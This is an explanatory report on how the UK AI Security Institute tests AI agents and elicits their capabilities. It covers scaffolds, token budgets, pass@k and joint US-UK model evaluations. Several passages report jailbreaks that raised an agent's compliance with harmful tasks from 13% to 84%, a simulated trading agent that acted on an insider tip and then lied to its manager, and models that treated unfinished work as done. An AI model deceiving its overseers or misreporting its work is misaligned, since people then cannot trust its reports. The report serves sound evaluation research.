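# How the UK AI Security Institute evaluates AI agents and elicits their capabilities

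## Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most advanced AI models, before and after their release, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Much of this testing concerns agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so it can take many steps towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. An agent's score depends on the model, the software around it, the number of tries the agent gets and the amount of computing it may use. Elicitation means setting up these other factors, after training, so that the model performs as well as it can.

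### The institute and its access to models

The government launched the institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AISI says it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was first called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better fits a focus on risks with security implications: weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects and announced a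 new team on criminal misuse. It also quoted Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". That seems to have been true of agent testing, since AISI has used the same evaluation software and the same kinds of security exercise before and after the change of name.

In July 2026 the government broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it there.

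AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and is not a regulator. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements.

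The gap affected AISI's access to models that autumn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), drawing on a Telegraph story, reports that the US government had dropped its request by then.

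### One run, step by step

AISI often tests agents on capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player must find a string (the flag) hidden in a computer system. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* documents 78 such challenges in AISI's public collection of ready-made tests. In one, the agent can read a file, unpackme.flag.py, and must find the flag inside it.

Before the run starts, the evaluation software copies the file into a sandbox, an isolated container meant to keep the agent away from everything else. It then sends the model a prompt containing the task and general instructions about the tools and how to submit an answer. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations, shows an agent for these challenges with two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing text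 in an agreed format. The software recognises the call, executes the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before it writes its next message.

A successful run could go like this:

1. The model writes that it should look at the file first, and calls the shell tool to print it.
2. The file's contents come back. They are a short Python program that decrypts a block of scrambled text, using a key in the same file, and then executes whatever comes out.
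3. The model reasons that it only needs to read the decrypted text, not execute it. It calls the Python tool with a copy of the program in which the last line prints the text instead.
4. An error message comes back, because the model mistyped a variable name. The model corrects the name and calls the tool again.
5. The output now shows the decrypted code, with the flag in it.
6. The model calls a special submit tool with the flag as its answer. A scoring function finds the right flag in the submission, and the run stops.

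This cycle of reasoning, calling a tool, reading the result and repeating is called the ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting". AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes it as the most common design for agents. A run can also stop without a solution. The InterCode set-up ends a run after three wrong submissions or 50 messages, and an evaluator can add limits on time, cost or the amount of text.

The scaffold is everything in the example apart from the model: the prompts, the tools, the loop, the way errors are returned, the submit tool and the stopping rules. The same model can get different results on the same challenge with different scaffolds. If this scaffold had ended the run at the first error message, the model would have failed the task, even though it only needed to correct a typing error to solve it.

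Evaluators measure the length of a run in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. The context window, a property of the model, is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at one time. The evaluator chooses the token budget, which is the total number of tokens one attempt may use.

A token budget can run down quickly because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 20 steps the conversation is 20,000 tokens long and may still fit easily into the context window. But the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, all of which count toward the budget if the evaluator includes repeated tokens. In a longer run, the context window also fills up. The scaffold must then either end the run or shorten the earlier part of the conversation, for instance by replacing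 it with a summary, which is known as context compaction.

The transcript is the full log of the run, with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. For the flag exercise above, it might fill a page or two, but harder tasks produce much longer transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI case study, drew on 6,390 transcripts from cyber tasks, many of them over 10,000 words long. The score records only whether the agent found the flag, so evaluators need the transcript to work out why an agent failed.

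### Ways to get more out of a model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines elicitation experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have done. That is a large effect for work that leaves the underlying model alone or changes it only slightly. AISI's publications and documentation between them cover eight main methods:

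- Better prompts help because a model that has clear instructions, and a nudge to plan or to split up the problem, makes fewer mistakes about what the task requires.
- With tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, the model can look up or test what it would otherwise have to guess.
- Sampling settings, above all the temperature, control how predictable or varied the model's output is, and an evaluator can search for the values at which it scores best.
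- A better scaffold keeps a run alive after a mistake, for example by handling errors well or by having a second copy of the model criticise the first one's work.
- Repeated attempts give the agent more chances to hit on an approach that works, and where there are several candidate answers a grader can pick the best.
- Larger budgets let an agent finish work that a limit would have cut short; AISI reported in 2026 that raising the caps on compute changes the capability it measures.
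- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from the domain of the test, makes the model more practised at that kind of task.
- Removing refusals, whether by retrying, by a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or by using a version of the model without them, turns tasks the model would have declined into tasks it attempts.

An outside evaluator can do most of this with ordinary access to a model, but fine-tuning and removing refusals are harder without the developer's help. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, along with the ability to switch safeguards off and access to fine-tuning. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so AISI cannot insist on this access, and what they agree to provide affects its measurements.

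The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on which users it is meant to represent. A novice with a chatbot will not build a multi-agent scaffold, but a well-funded criminal group might, so a score after heavy elicitation is better evidence of what the group could do than of what the novice could do. Elicitation can also push a score too high. If an evaluator tunes a prompt on the same tasks used for testing, the score partly measures the tuning, so AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing.

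### Counting repeated attempts

Because agent runs involve chance, the same model with the same scaffold may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report the results in one of two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts.

The two can be far apart. Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

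pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its pass@10 is about 65%. Its pass@22 is just over 90%. The same model can therefore score 10% or 65% depending on how many attempts it gets.

The calculation works for a single task, or for a set of tasks on which the agent has the same 10% chance on every attempt. An average of 10% over a whole benchmark is not enough to determine pass@10. If the agent always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 10%, because more attempts don't help with tasks it cannot solve. An evaluator who wants to know pass@10 therefore has to run the attempts.

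It also matters that attempts are independent, meaning that each starts with a clean sandbox and no memory of earlier tries. The three submissions in the InterCode set-up are not independent, because they belong to one run and the agent knows that its first submission was wrong when it makes its second. That knowledge is a form of oracle feedback, which many real attackers would lack, though someone trying passwords does learn whether each one works.

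Pass@10 is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can fail nine times unnoticed and will recognise success, but pass@1 is more realistic if the first failure alerts the defenders.

### What a low score can mean

An agent can fail a task because the model lacks the ability, or because a tool was missing, the prompt was unclear, a safeguard blocked the answer or the budget ran out. The score looks the same in every case, so evaluators often treat it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

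Until April 2026, for example, the default agent in AISI's version of InterCode could get stuck in a loop when a content filter stopped the model's output, hitting the same stop repeatedly until it reached the message limit. Inspect Evals fixed this by switching to Inspect's ReAct agent. A run that ended in the old loop would have counted as a failure to find the flag, even though the model had barely started searching.

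Unfinished runs raise the same difficulty. When Inspect Evals tested three models on the 78 challenges in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% and GPT-5.1 solved 90%. Gemini 3 Pro had completed 42 challenges when many of its remaining runs stalled for more than 40 minutes each, so Inspect Evals did not give it a score. Counting the missing runs as failures would have capped its score at 54%, which would have looked like a measure of the model's ability.

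Comparisons over time need similar care. The best result in the original Google DeepMind tests on InterCode was 30%, by Gemini Ultra 1.0. Most of the rise from 30% to 94% is surely real progress in the models. But the older agent had only a Bash shell, while the newer one also had a dedicated Python tool, and the two sets of tasks differed slightly. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the test.

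## The institute's first accounts of its method, 2024

By early 2024 AISI was testing models before their release. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported in *Third progress report* (2024) that it had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, some of which were helping to build its tests. Its work on autonomous systems would examine whether an AI system could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.

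AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) came out four days later and lists agent evaluations as one of four kinds of test. The others are automated sets of questions, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards) and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. That is a reasonable worry, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them, but the secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether a poor result was due to the model or to the agent built around it.

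The same publication describes two agent demonstrations from the Bletchley summit. In one, by the evaluation group METR, an agent was instructed only to steal a student volunteer's login details. It made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but did not complete all the steps of setting up an email account and a fake university website. A human accomplice could have done some of these steps for it, such as opening the email account. In the other, by Apollo Research, a simulated trading agent received an illegal insider tip and acted on it 70% of the time, then often lied to its manager. AISI warned that these were demonstrations rather than robust research.

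### Five anonymous models

In May, AISI (2024) published its first technical results, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It evaluated five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The evaluations included agent tests in hacking and software engineering.

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges: 83 public ones for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones that experts wrote for AISI. The agents had a Python interpreter, a command line and tools for editing files. For the harder challenges, AISI added the specialist software that human players use. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. At university level they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file, but made no progress on the other types of problem. AISI used the private challenges to check whether models were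 remembering solutions, because solutions to the public ones may be in their training data. The models did about as well on the private challenges, so leaked solutions probably don't explain the results.

For software engineering, AISI sorted tasks by how long a human expert would need.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | under 1 hour | over 4 hours, up to 20 |
| Example | fixing a problem on a Linux machine | building a web app |
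| Token budget per attempt | 300,000 | 10 million |
| Runs per variant of a task | 10 | 5 |
| Purple and Blue models | completed 20–40% | completed none |
| Green model | completed under 10% | not tested |

AISI also looked at why attempts failed. On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they planned well at first but did not test their solutions enough or go back to correct early errors. They also sometimes treated unfinished parts of the work as done.

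The hacking and software percentages are not comparable because the hacking figures are pass@3 and the software figures are pass@1. The results also became outdated quickly, as the InterCode scores from February 2026 show.

AISI based its agent's scaffold on the ReAct loop and tested it on GAIA, a public benchmark of tasks for general AI assistants. The agent scored 25%, just ahead of a scaffold called FRIDAY (24%) and behind the leader, Multi-Agent Experiment v0.1 (32%). AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, says that the institute had been working to make its internal agents as strong as possible and mentions the top-three place.

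The GAIA check is useful but limited. The leading agent solved over a quarter more of the tasks than AISI's did, so better results were possible even on the benchmark AISI had chosen. A GAIA score also depends on the model inside the scaffold, and AISI did not name the one it had used. GAIA also shows little about tasks that take an expert 20 hours. A better scaffold might have reduced the models' failure to test their own work, and AISI said it planned to try scaffolds with several agents. The zero on long tasks came from a handful of runs with one fairly good agent, so it is weak evidence about what a determined user could have got from these models.

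### Searching for the ceiling

AISI addressed this problem in October in "Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems", which gave its thinking to date rather than firm recommendations. It listed five elicitation methods: prompts, sampling settings, fine-tuning, breaking safeguards and scaffolding. The list didn't include larger token budgets, although AISI had set token limits in its own tests that spring and later found that these limits matter a good deal.

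AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the "ceiling" of what a well-motivated actor could achieve with a model. Users can improve a model with new tools or further training in ways that evaluators don't foresee. AISI also noted a concern that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests.

This was more cautious than what two of its researchers, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, had written a month earlier about tests in which a model answers written questions. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, they explained that AISI would ideally repeat elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. As a compromise, they wrote, AISI did it once, with as many promising techniques as possible, to estimate the "upper bound" of what highly skilled users could get. "Upper bound" is too strong,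 because trying many techniques only reveals the best result among them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

The May tests had produced some evidence on one of the five methods, breaking safeguards. AISI developed a simple attack for each of four models, and all four complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not make answers to harmless questions on similar subjects substantially less accurate, so an evaluator can sometimes remove refusals without damaging the ability under test. However, the tests covered only single answers, and an agent may need to keep cooperating over many steps. AISI listed the effect of such attacks on longer tasks as something still to study.

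### Keeping tuning and testing apart

More elicitation also makes it easier to overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same ten tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whatever the prompt. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of producing eight or more correct answers by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 prompts scores that high is about 67%. The evaluator might then report 80% for a model that would average 50% on new tasks.

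AISI guards against this by keeping tuning tasks separate from test tasks, a standard practice in machine learning. For question-answer tests, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described three sets: a training set that supplies worked examples for the prompt, a validation set for finding which techniques work best, and a test set for the final score. The researchers usually generated five answers per question and averaged the grades, which made a lucky result less likely to determine which technique they chose.

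AISI also planned its evaluations before it had access to the model, a practice it called preregistration. Staff wrote and reviewed the methods, baselines, planned analysis and a draft of the report in advance. The plan included a protocol for elicitation but left out the final prompts, set-up and settings, which is reasonable because nobody can know which prompt suits a model before trying it.

Unless the protocol fixes how much effort to spend, evaluators could stop tuning when a result looks about right, or carry on when it looks too low. Preregistration in science often means putting the plan in a public register, where readers can compare it with the results. AISI described internal review with feedback from its research directors and external advisers, which improves the quality of the work but doesn't give outside readers a plan to check the results against. A more detailed protocol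 for elicitation experiments followed in July 2025.

### Three tiers of testing

Elicitation takes time, and developers may want to release a model soon. In "Early lessons" AISI described a pilot system with three levels of effort:

- Light testing uses automated evaluations to look quickly for problems across many areas. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
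- Standard testing adds elicitation by hand for the particular model, new ways of attacking its safeguards and some work by human experts. It takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies with human participants, and can take several weeks.

Worrying or surprising results at one level trigger testing at the next. Testing a model at all three levels in turn could easily take a month or more.

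The first step is the weak point, because elicitation tailored to the model starts only with standard testing. A model that needs a good scaffold to show a dangerous ability might do badly in the light tests and never get one. AISI named as an open question whether lower tiers give false negatives. It could find out by running the heavier tests on some models that look unremarkable in the light ones, but that would use up time the tiers are supposed to save.

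### What AISI asked of developers

AISI asked for the version of each model meant for the public, along with the "helpful only" version and fine-tuning access. Testing both versions lets an evaluator separate what the model can do from what its safeguards allow. By 2026 AISI, as a trusted testing partner, could disable developers' built-in filters, so it had obtained at least part of the access it wanted.

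AISI also asked for regular technical discussions with the people who knew the model best. They could tell AISI which elicitation techniques worked and share their internal results. If a developer's agent solved 60% of a set of tasks and AISI's solved 40%, for example, AISI would know that its own set-up was probably missing something.

AISI also asked for enough time to test models before release. One option was to do most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer would release. AISI also left open how similar the two must be, and a prompt or scaffold tuned on the proxy might not be the best one for the final model. It also raised the idea that developers could guarantee not to log its tests, to keep them from leaking.

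A month later, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models. They expected the institute to gain more power and independence from government plans to put it on a statutory footing, but in 2026 it still had no statutory power to access models.

### Tuning each model or comparing them fairly

AISI interprets a new model's score by comparing it with the scores of humans or other models. This raises the question of how much effort evaluators should spend on tuning the set-up for each model, which "Early lessons" left unresolved.

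Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of tasks with a standard scaffold and model B solves 45%. After two weeks of tuning the scaffold for model A alone, A's score rises to 55%. The 55% is the better guide to the risk from A, because a skilled attacker could tune the scaffold too. But it doesn't show that A is more capable than B, because B might also have gained from similar tuning.

Using the same scaffold for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it important to optimise elicitation separately for each model, since some respond particularly well to examples in the prompt and others are sensitive to temperature. A common set-up may suit one model better, especially if its designers developed it on that model or a close relative.

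AISI's researchers spent more time on a model when it came from an unfamiliar family, when new techniques became available or when early results suggested that it might beat the previous best. Equal effort on every model would be fairer but would take a lot of resources, and AISI did not aim for it. Uneven effort is sensible for finding dangerous abilities, but it is a drawback when measuring progress. If the apparent leader gets extra tuning and the older models don't, the gap between them will look larger than it is. Reporting one score with a common scaffold and another after tuning would separate the two purposes. AISI soon compared models in practice, in its joint tests with US AISI in late 2024.

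### The bounty for scaffolds

On 5 November 2024, in *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty*, AISI asked outsiders for new tests of autonomous abilities, such as whether a system can replicate itself across the internet, and for agent scaffolds it could buy or license. The scaffolds had to work within Inspect and improve performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. AISI wanted them so that it would not underestimate models, which fits its admission two weeks earlier that it was far from eliciting their full capabilities.

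Applicants first submitted a design or proposal. AISI extended the deadline for these from 30 November to 14 December because of high interest. Those who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs. AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and finished work was due by 15 March 2025. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, a one-day event in London in support of the bounty, offered workshops and a separate £3,400 prize pool for evaluation designs.

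The new tests had to meet a written standard, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, which covered elicitation in some detail. It required developers to use Inspect's basic agent by default and to build a custom one if that would materially improve performance. Developers also had to run a leading model on their test and read the logs for faulty tools or other errors that could lower its score. Finally, they had to ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have their own tools, and an agent without them may look less capable than it is.

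AISI does not appear to have published the outcome of the bounty. Its list of organisational posts up to December 2025 includes the bounty's launch but no announcement of winners or of scaffolds it had bought. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement register, records a £2.3 million contract with the company Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025. The dates closely match the bounty's, so this fund may have paid for it, but the notice does not name the bounty or mention scaffolds.

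## Joint US–UK tests and comparison with reference models

In May 2024 AISI was still testing models on its own and using made-up names for them in its published results. By the end of the year it was testing models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and publishing their real names. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share access to them, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

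The two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both institutes ran their own tests before each model's release and shared their first findings with the developer. They also ran the tests on several older models, known as reference models, to help interpret the new scores.

### The shared procedure

In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe five steps:

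1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments to fix what they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development tasks and worked on making them rarer.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote the report.

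In AISI's hacking tests, the development tasks were different challenges in the same format as the test tasks. In its software tests, the development tasks were variants of some of the test tasks, so gains from tuning on them could carry over more easily to the final score.

US AISI and UK AISI did not run the full Sonnet test a second time, but they corrected some bugs after the first run. AISI's Python tool had been timing out, and the agent had not been using the target machine's name, which was stored outside the prompt. Fixing both problems raised the scores. Because the prompt had been ambiguous, AISI also manually gave credit where the agent had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format.

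These repairs are reasonable, since failures caused by a broken tool don't measure the model's ability. But staff made them after seeing the test results, and they are more likely to notice faults that one model runs into than faults that affect only the others. It is safer to go back to the development tasks, as the institutes did for o1.

The agents used a ReAct loop with a shell, Python, file-editing tools and, for hacking tasks, software for reverse-engineering compiled programs. The run normally ended when the agent submitted an answer. On some tasks, where a user could easily tell whether the answer was right, the agent could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of time, which is a form of oracle feedback.

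### Why a new score needs reference models

Suppose a new model solves 45% of a set of hacking challenges. That could mean the model is good or that the challenges are easy. If a model that has been public for six months solves 43% with the same agent and the same number of attempts, the new one probably adds little to what attackers can already do. If the older model solves 10%, the new one is more worrying.

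The US and UK institutes compared Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its June 2024 predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared OpenAI's o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. They said, roughly, that they chose these models because two of them had been available for months, which gave the institutes a point of reference for real-world effects.

The "best reference model" in a headline result is sometimes the best of only some of the reference models listed. In the Sonnet report, US AISI's hacking results include o1-preview, while UK AISI's compare Sonnet only with its predecessor and GPT-4o.

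### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 32 private and 15 from a public competition. Experts graded them by the skill level they require, such as "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer with little knowledge of security) or "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years' professional experience).

With ten attempts per task, Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, compared with 82% for the older Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. At apprentice level, it solved 36% of 14 tasks, one task more than the older Sonnet (29%), and GPT-4o solved none. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5% of these, one challenge fewer than the best reference model (35%).

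AISI also investigated some failures by giving the agent hints or stepping in during a run. In a challenge called My Place, Sonnet consistently found two of three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another challenge, it failed to write a working exploit even when AISI gave it the right strategy and skeleton code. Failing with help is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a low score alone, because the agent is less likely to have merely misunderstood the task or started badly, but AISI ran these checks on only three tasks.

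US AISI measured the effect of one elicitation method by asking biology questions with and without a Python interpreter. Python clearly improved Sonnet's answers about DNA and protein sequences, to slightly above the level of human experts, but had no clear effect on questions about cloning DNA. In the later test of o1, taking the model's most frequent answer out of 20 raised its cloning score to about expert level. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results.

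The Sonnet test also examined whether a jailbreak still works when an agent has to take several steps, a question AISI had left open in May. A simple attack raised the agent's compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. On the tasks it agreed to do, it performed about as well with the attack as without. Simulated tools made the tasks easier than real crimes, so the result may not hold for longer and harder work.

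### OpenAI's o1

The results for o1, which METR also tested, were mixed.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: Cybench, 40 tasks | pass@10 | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI: Cybench, 40 tasks | pass@1 | 35% | 30% |
| AISI: hacking, technical non-expert | pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
| AISI: hacking, apprentice | pass@10 | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| AISI: software engineering | pass@1 | 50% | 67% |
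| AISI: general reasoning | pass@1 | 57% | 58% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | average score | 48% | 49% |

On Cybench, US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and capped each attempt at 100 messages. o1 solved 18 tasks and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. No model solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

The ten-point lead is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about eight points, which reflects how much the result might change with a different selection of tasks. Comparing the models task by task is more informative. o1 solved every task that the reference models solved, and Sonnet failed four tasks that o1 solved. If the two models were equally able, a task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to be solved by either, so the probability of o1 solving all four would be (1/2)^4,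 or about 6%. This is weak evidence that o1 was better at these challenges, and o1 solved one of the four in only one of ten attempts.

In AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, o1 scored below Sonnet at non-expert level. For apprentice level, the report's overview gives o1 a pass@10 of 46%, equal to Sonnet's, but the results section gives 36% on 13 tasks. Solving six of 13 tasks would give 46%, but no whole number of tasks gives 36%. That figure may have been copied by mistake from the apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, where o1 also scored 36%. Either way, AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models.

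### Why o1 could trail an older model

On software engineering, o1 scored 17 points lower than a model about six weeks older. The early version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which they suspected had lowered its score. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

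The detailed results fit that explanation. In the Bugged Tools tasks, an agent has to answer questions using tools that may be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 72% for Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. o1 is unlikely to have lost that much ability since its preview version, so a problem with tool calls is the likelier cause. On GAIA, o1 beat all the reference models at every level of difficulty.

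More attempts also removed most of o1's deficit. Across AISI's tasks of under an hour, o1 averaged 55% on pass@1, behind o1-preview at 60% and Sonnet at 58%. On pass@10, o1 came first with 84%, ahead of o1-preview at 80% and Sonnet at 81%. In software engineering, where the headline gap was 17 points, o1 and Sonnet tied on five of the six task groups when given ten attempts. So o1 could usually do the tasks but failed more often than the other models on a single attempt, as expected if some of its tool calls went wrong.

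The agent may also have suited Sonnet better. AISI says it corrected serious errors in its software agent after running the development tasks on Sonnet and GPT-4o, but did not otherwise adjust the design to raise scores. In the hacking tests, it used one type of agent, did not specialise it for o1 on individual tasks, and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available. AISI did not read every transcript of the software runs, so it may have missed attempts that failed because of minor formatting errors. It reviewed agent transcripts more systematically in a 2025 study.

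In the Sonnet test, the institutes deliberately optimised their agents for the two Sonnet models. They considered this conservative because it made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model. But if Sonnet is the reference in a later test, the same tuning puts the newer model at a disadvantage. A cautious evaluator would need to put at least as much work into the agent for each new model as went into the agent for the old one.

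The ranking also depends partly on what the evaluator keeps equal. The institutes gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, but a message from one model can cost far more than a message from another. o1 reasons at length before it acts, so its messages probably cost more. If so, equal spending would have given Sonnet more attempts and might have widened its lead. On the other hand, the limit of 100 messages may have held o1 back on Cybench, where it was still solving new challenges after the other models had levelled off.

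For these reasons, the institutes wrote that their results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would cost, so a determined user could probably get better performance from any of the models.

### What a reference model still controls for

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet twice, as the new model in the first report and as a reference model in the second. Its scores changed:

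| Test | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% |
| AISI hacking, apprentice level, pass@10 | 36% of 14 tasks | 46% of 13 tasks |
| AISI software engineering, pass@1 | 66% | 67% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score | 57% | 49% |

The model was the same, so chance and changes to the tests must account for the differences. The last row, from MLAgentBench, has the most known changes. In this benchmark an agent must improve a machine-learning model, and a score of 100% equals the best human result. In the first test US AISI allowed five attempts of 60 messages each, and most finished within four hours. In the second it allowed ten attempts of 100 messages each but stopped each one after two hours of tool use. Training models takes time, so the new time limit may well have lowered the score.

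On MLAgentBench, o1 scored 48% and Sonnet scored 49% under the same new conditions, so the two were level. Compared with Sonnet's old score of 57%, o1 would have looked clearly worse. This is the best argument for rerunning reference models each time, because doing so controls for the difficulty of the tasks, the limits on time and messages, the grading, and any bugs that affect all models equally.

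Comparison with a reference model can't correct for a change in the test set-up that affects models differently. Between the two joint reports, the June version of Sonnet fell from 46% to 30% on MLAgentBench, while GPT-4o went from 23% to 24%. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over its predecessor grew from 11 points to 19, although neither model had changed. Some of this is noise, since there were at most nine tasks. Still, a ten-point lead over a reference model could easily come from the test set-up, and an evaluator should see it under more than one set of conditions before reading much into it.

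### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026 AISI used reference models to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify the model. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability several months after closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare.

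AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated the delay by finding a closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways:

- On 70 separate hacking tasks, from non-expert to expert level, each model had five attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.
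- On a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself among the leaders.

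AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The estimate is coarse because it depends on which closed models exist for comparison. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in one test and Opus 4.5 in the other, and the gap of about three months between those two Anthropic releases accounts for much of the spread in the estimate. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range before it stalled, so a slightly easier step 12 might have produced a shorter estimate.

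The delay may also be different for newer models. By the time of the study, two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI acknowledged that GLM-5.2 catching up with a February model did not show how long open models would take to match these two.

Unequal costs had become a bigger problem since 2024. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. A comparison at equal cost could well show a smaller gap than one at equal token budgets, although V4-Pro might still get stuck at the same step every time. AISI also did no special elicitation for the open models and thought its set-up probably underestimated them slightly.

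### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, soon worked together again to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the release. The two bodies ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

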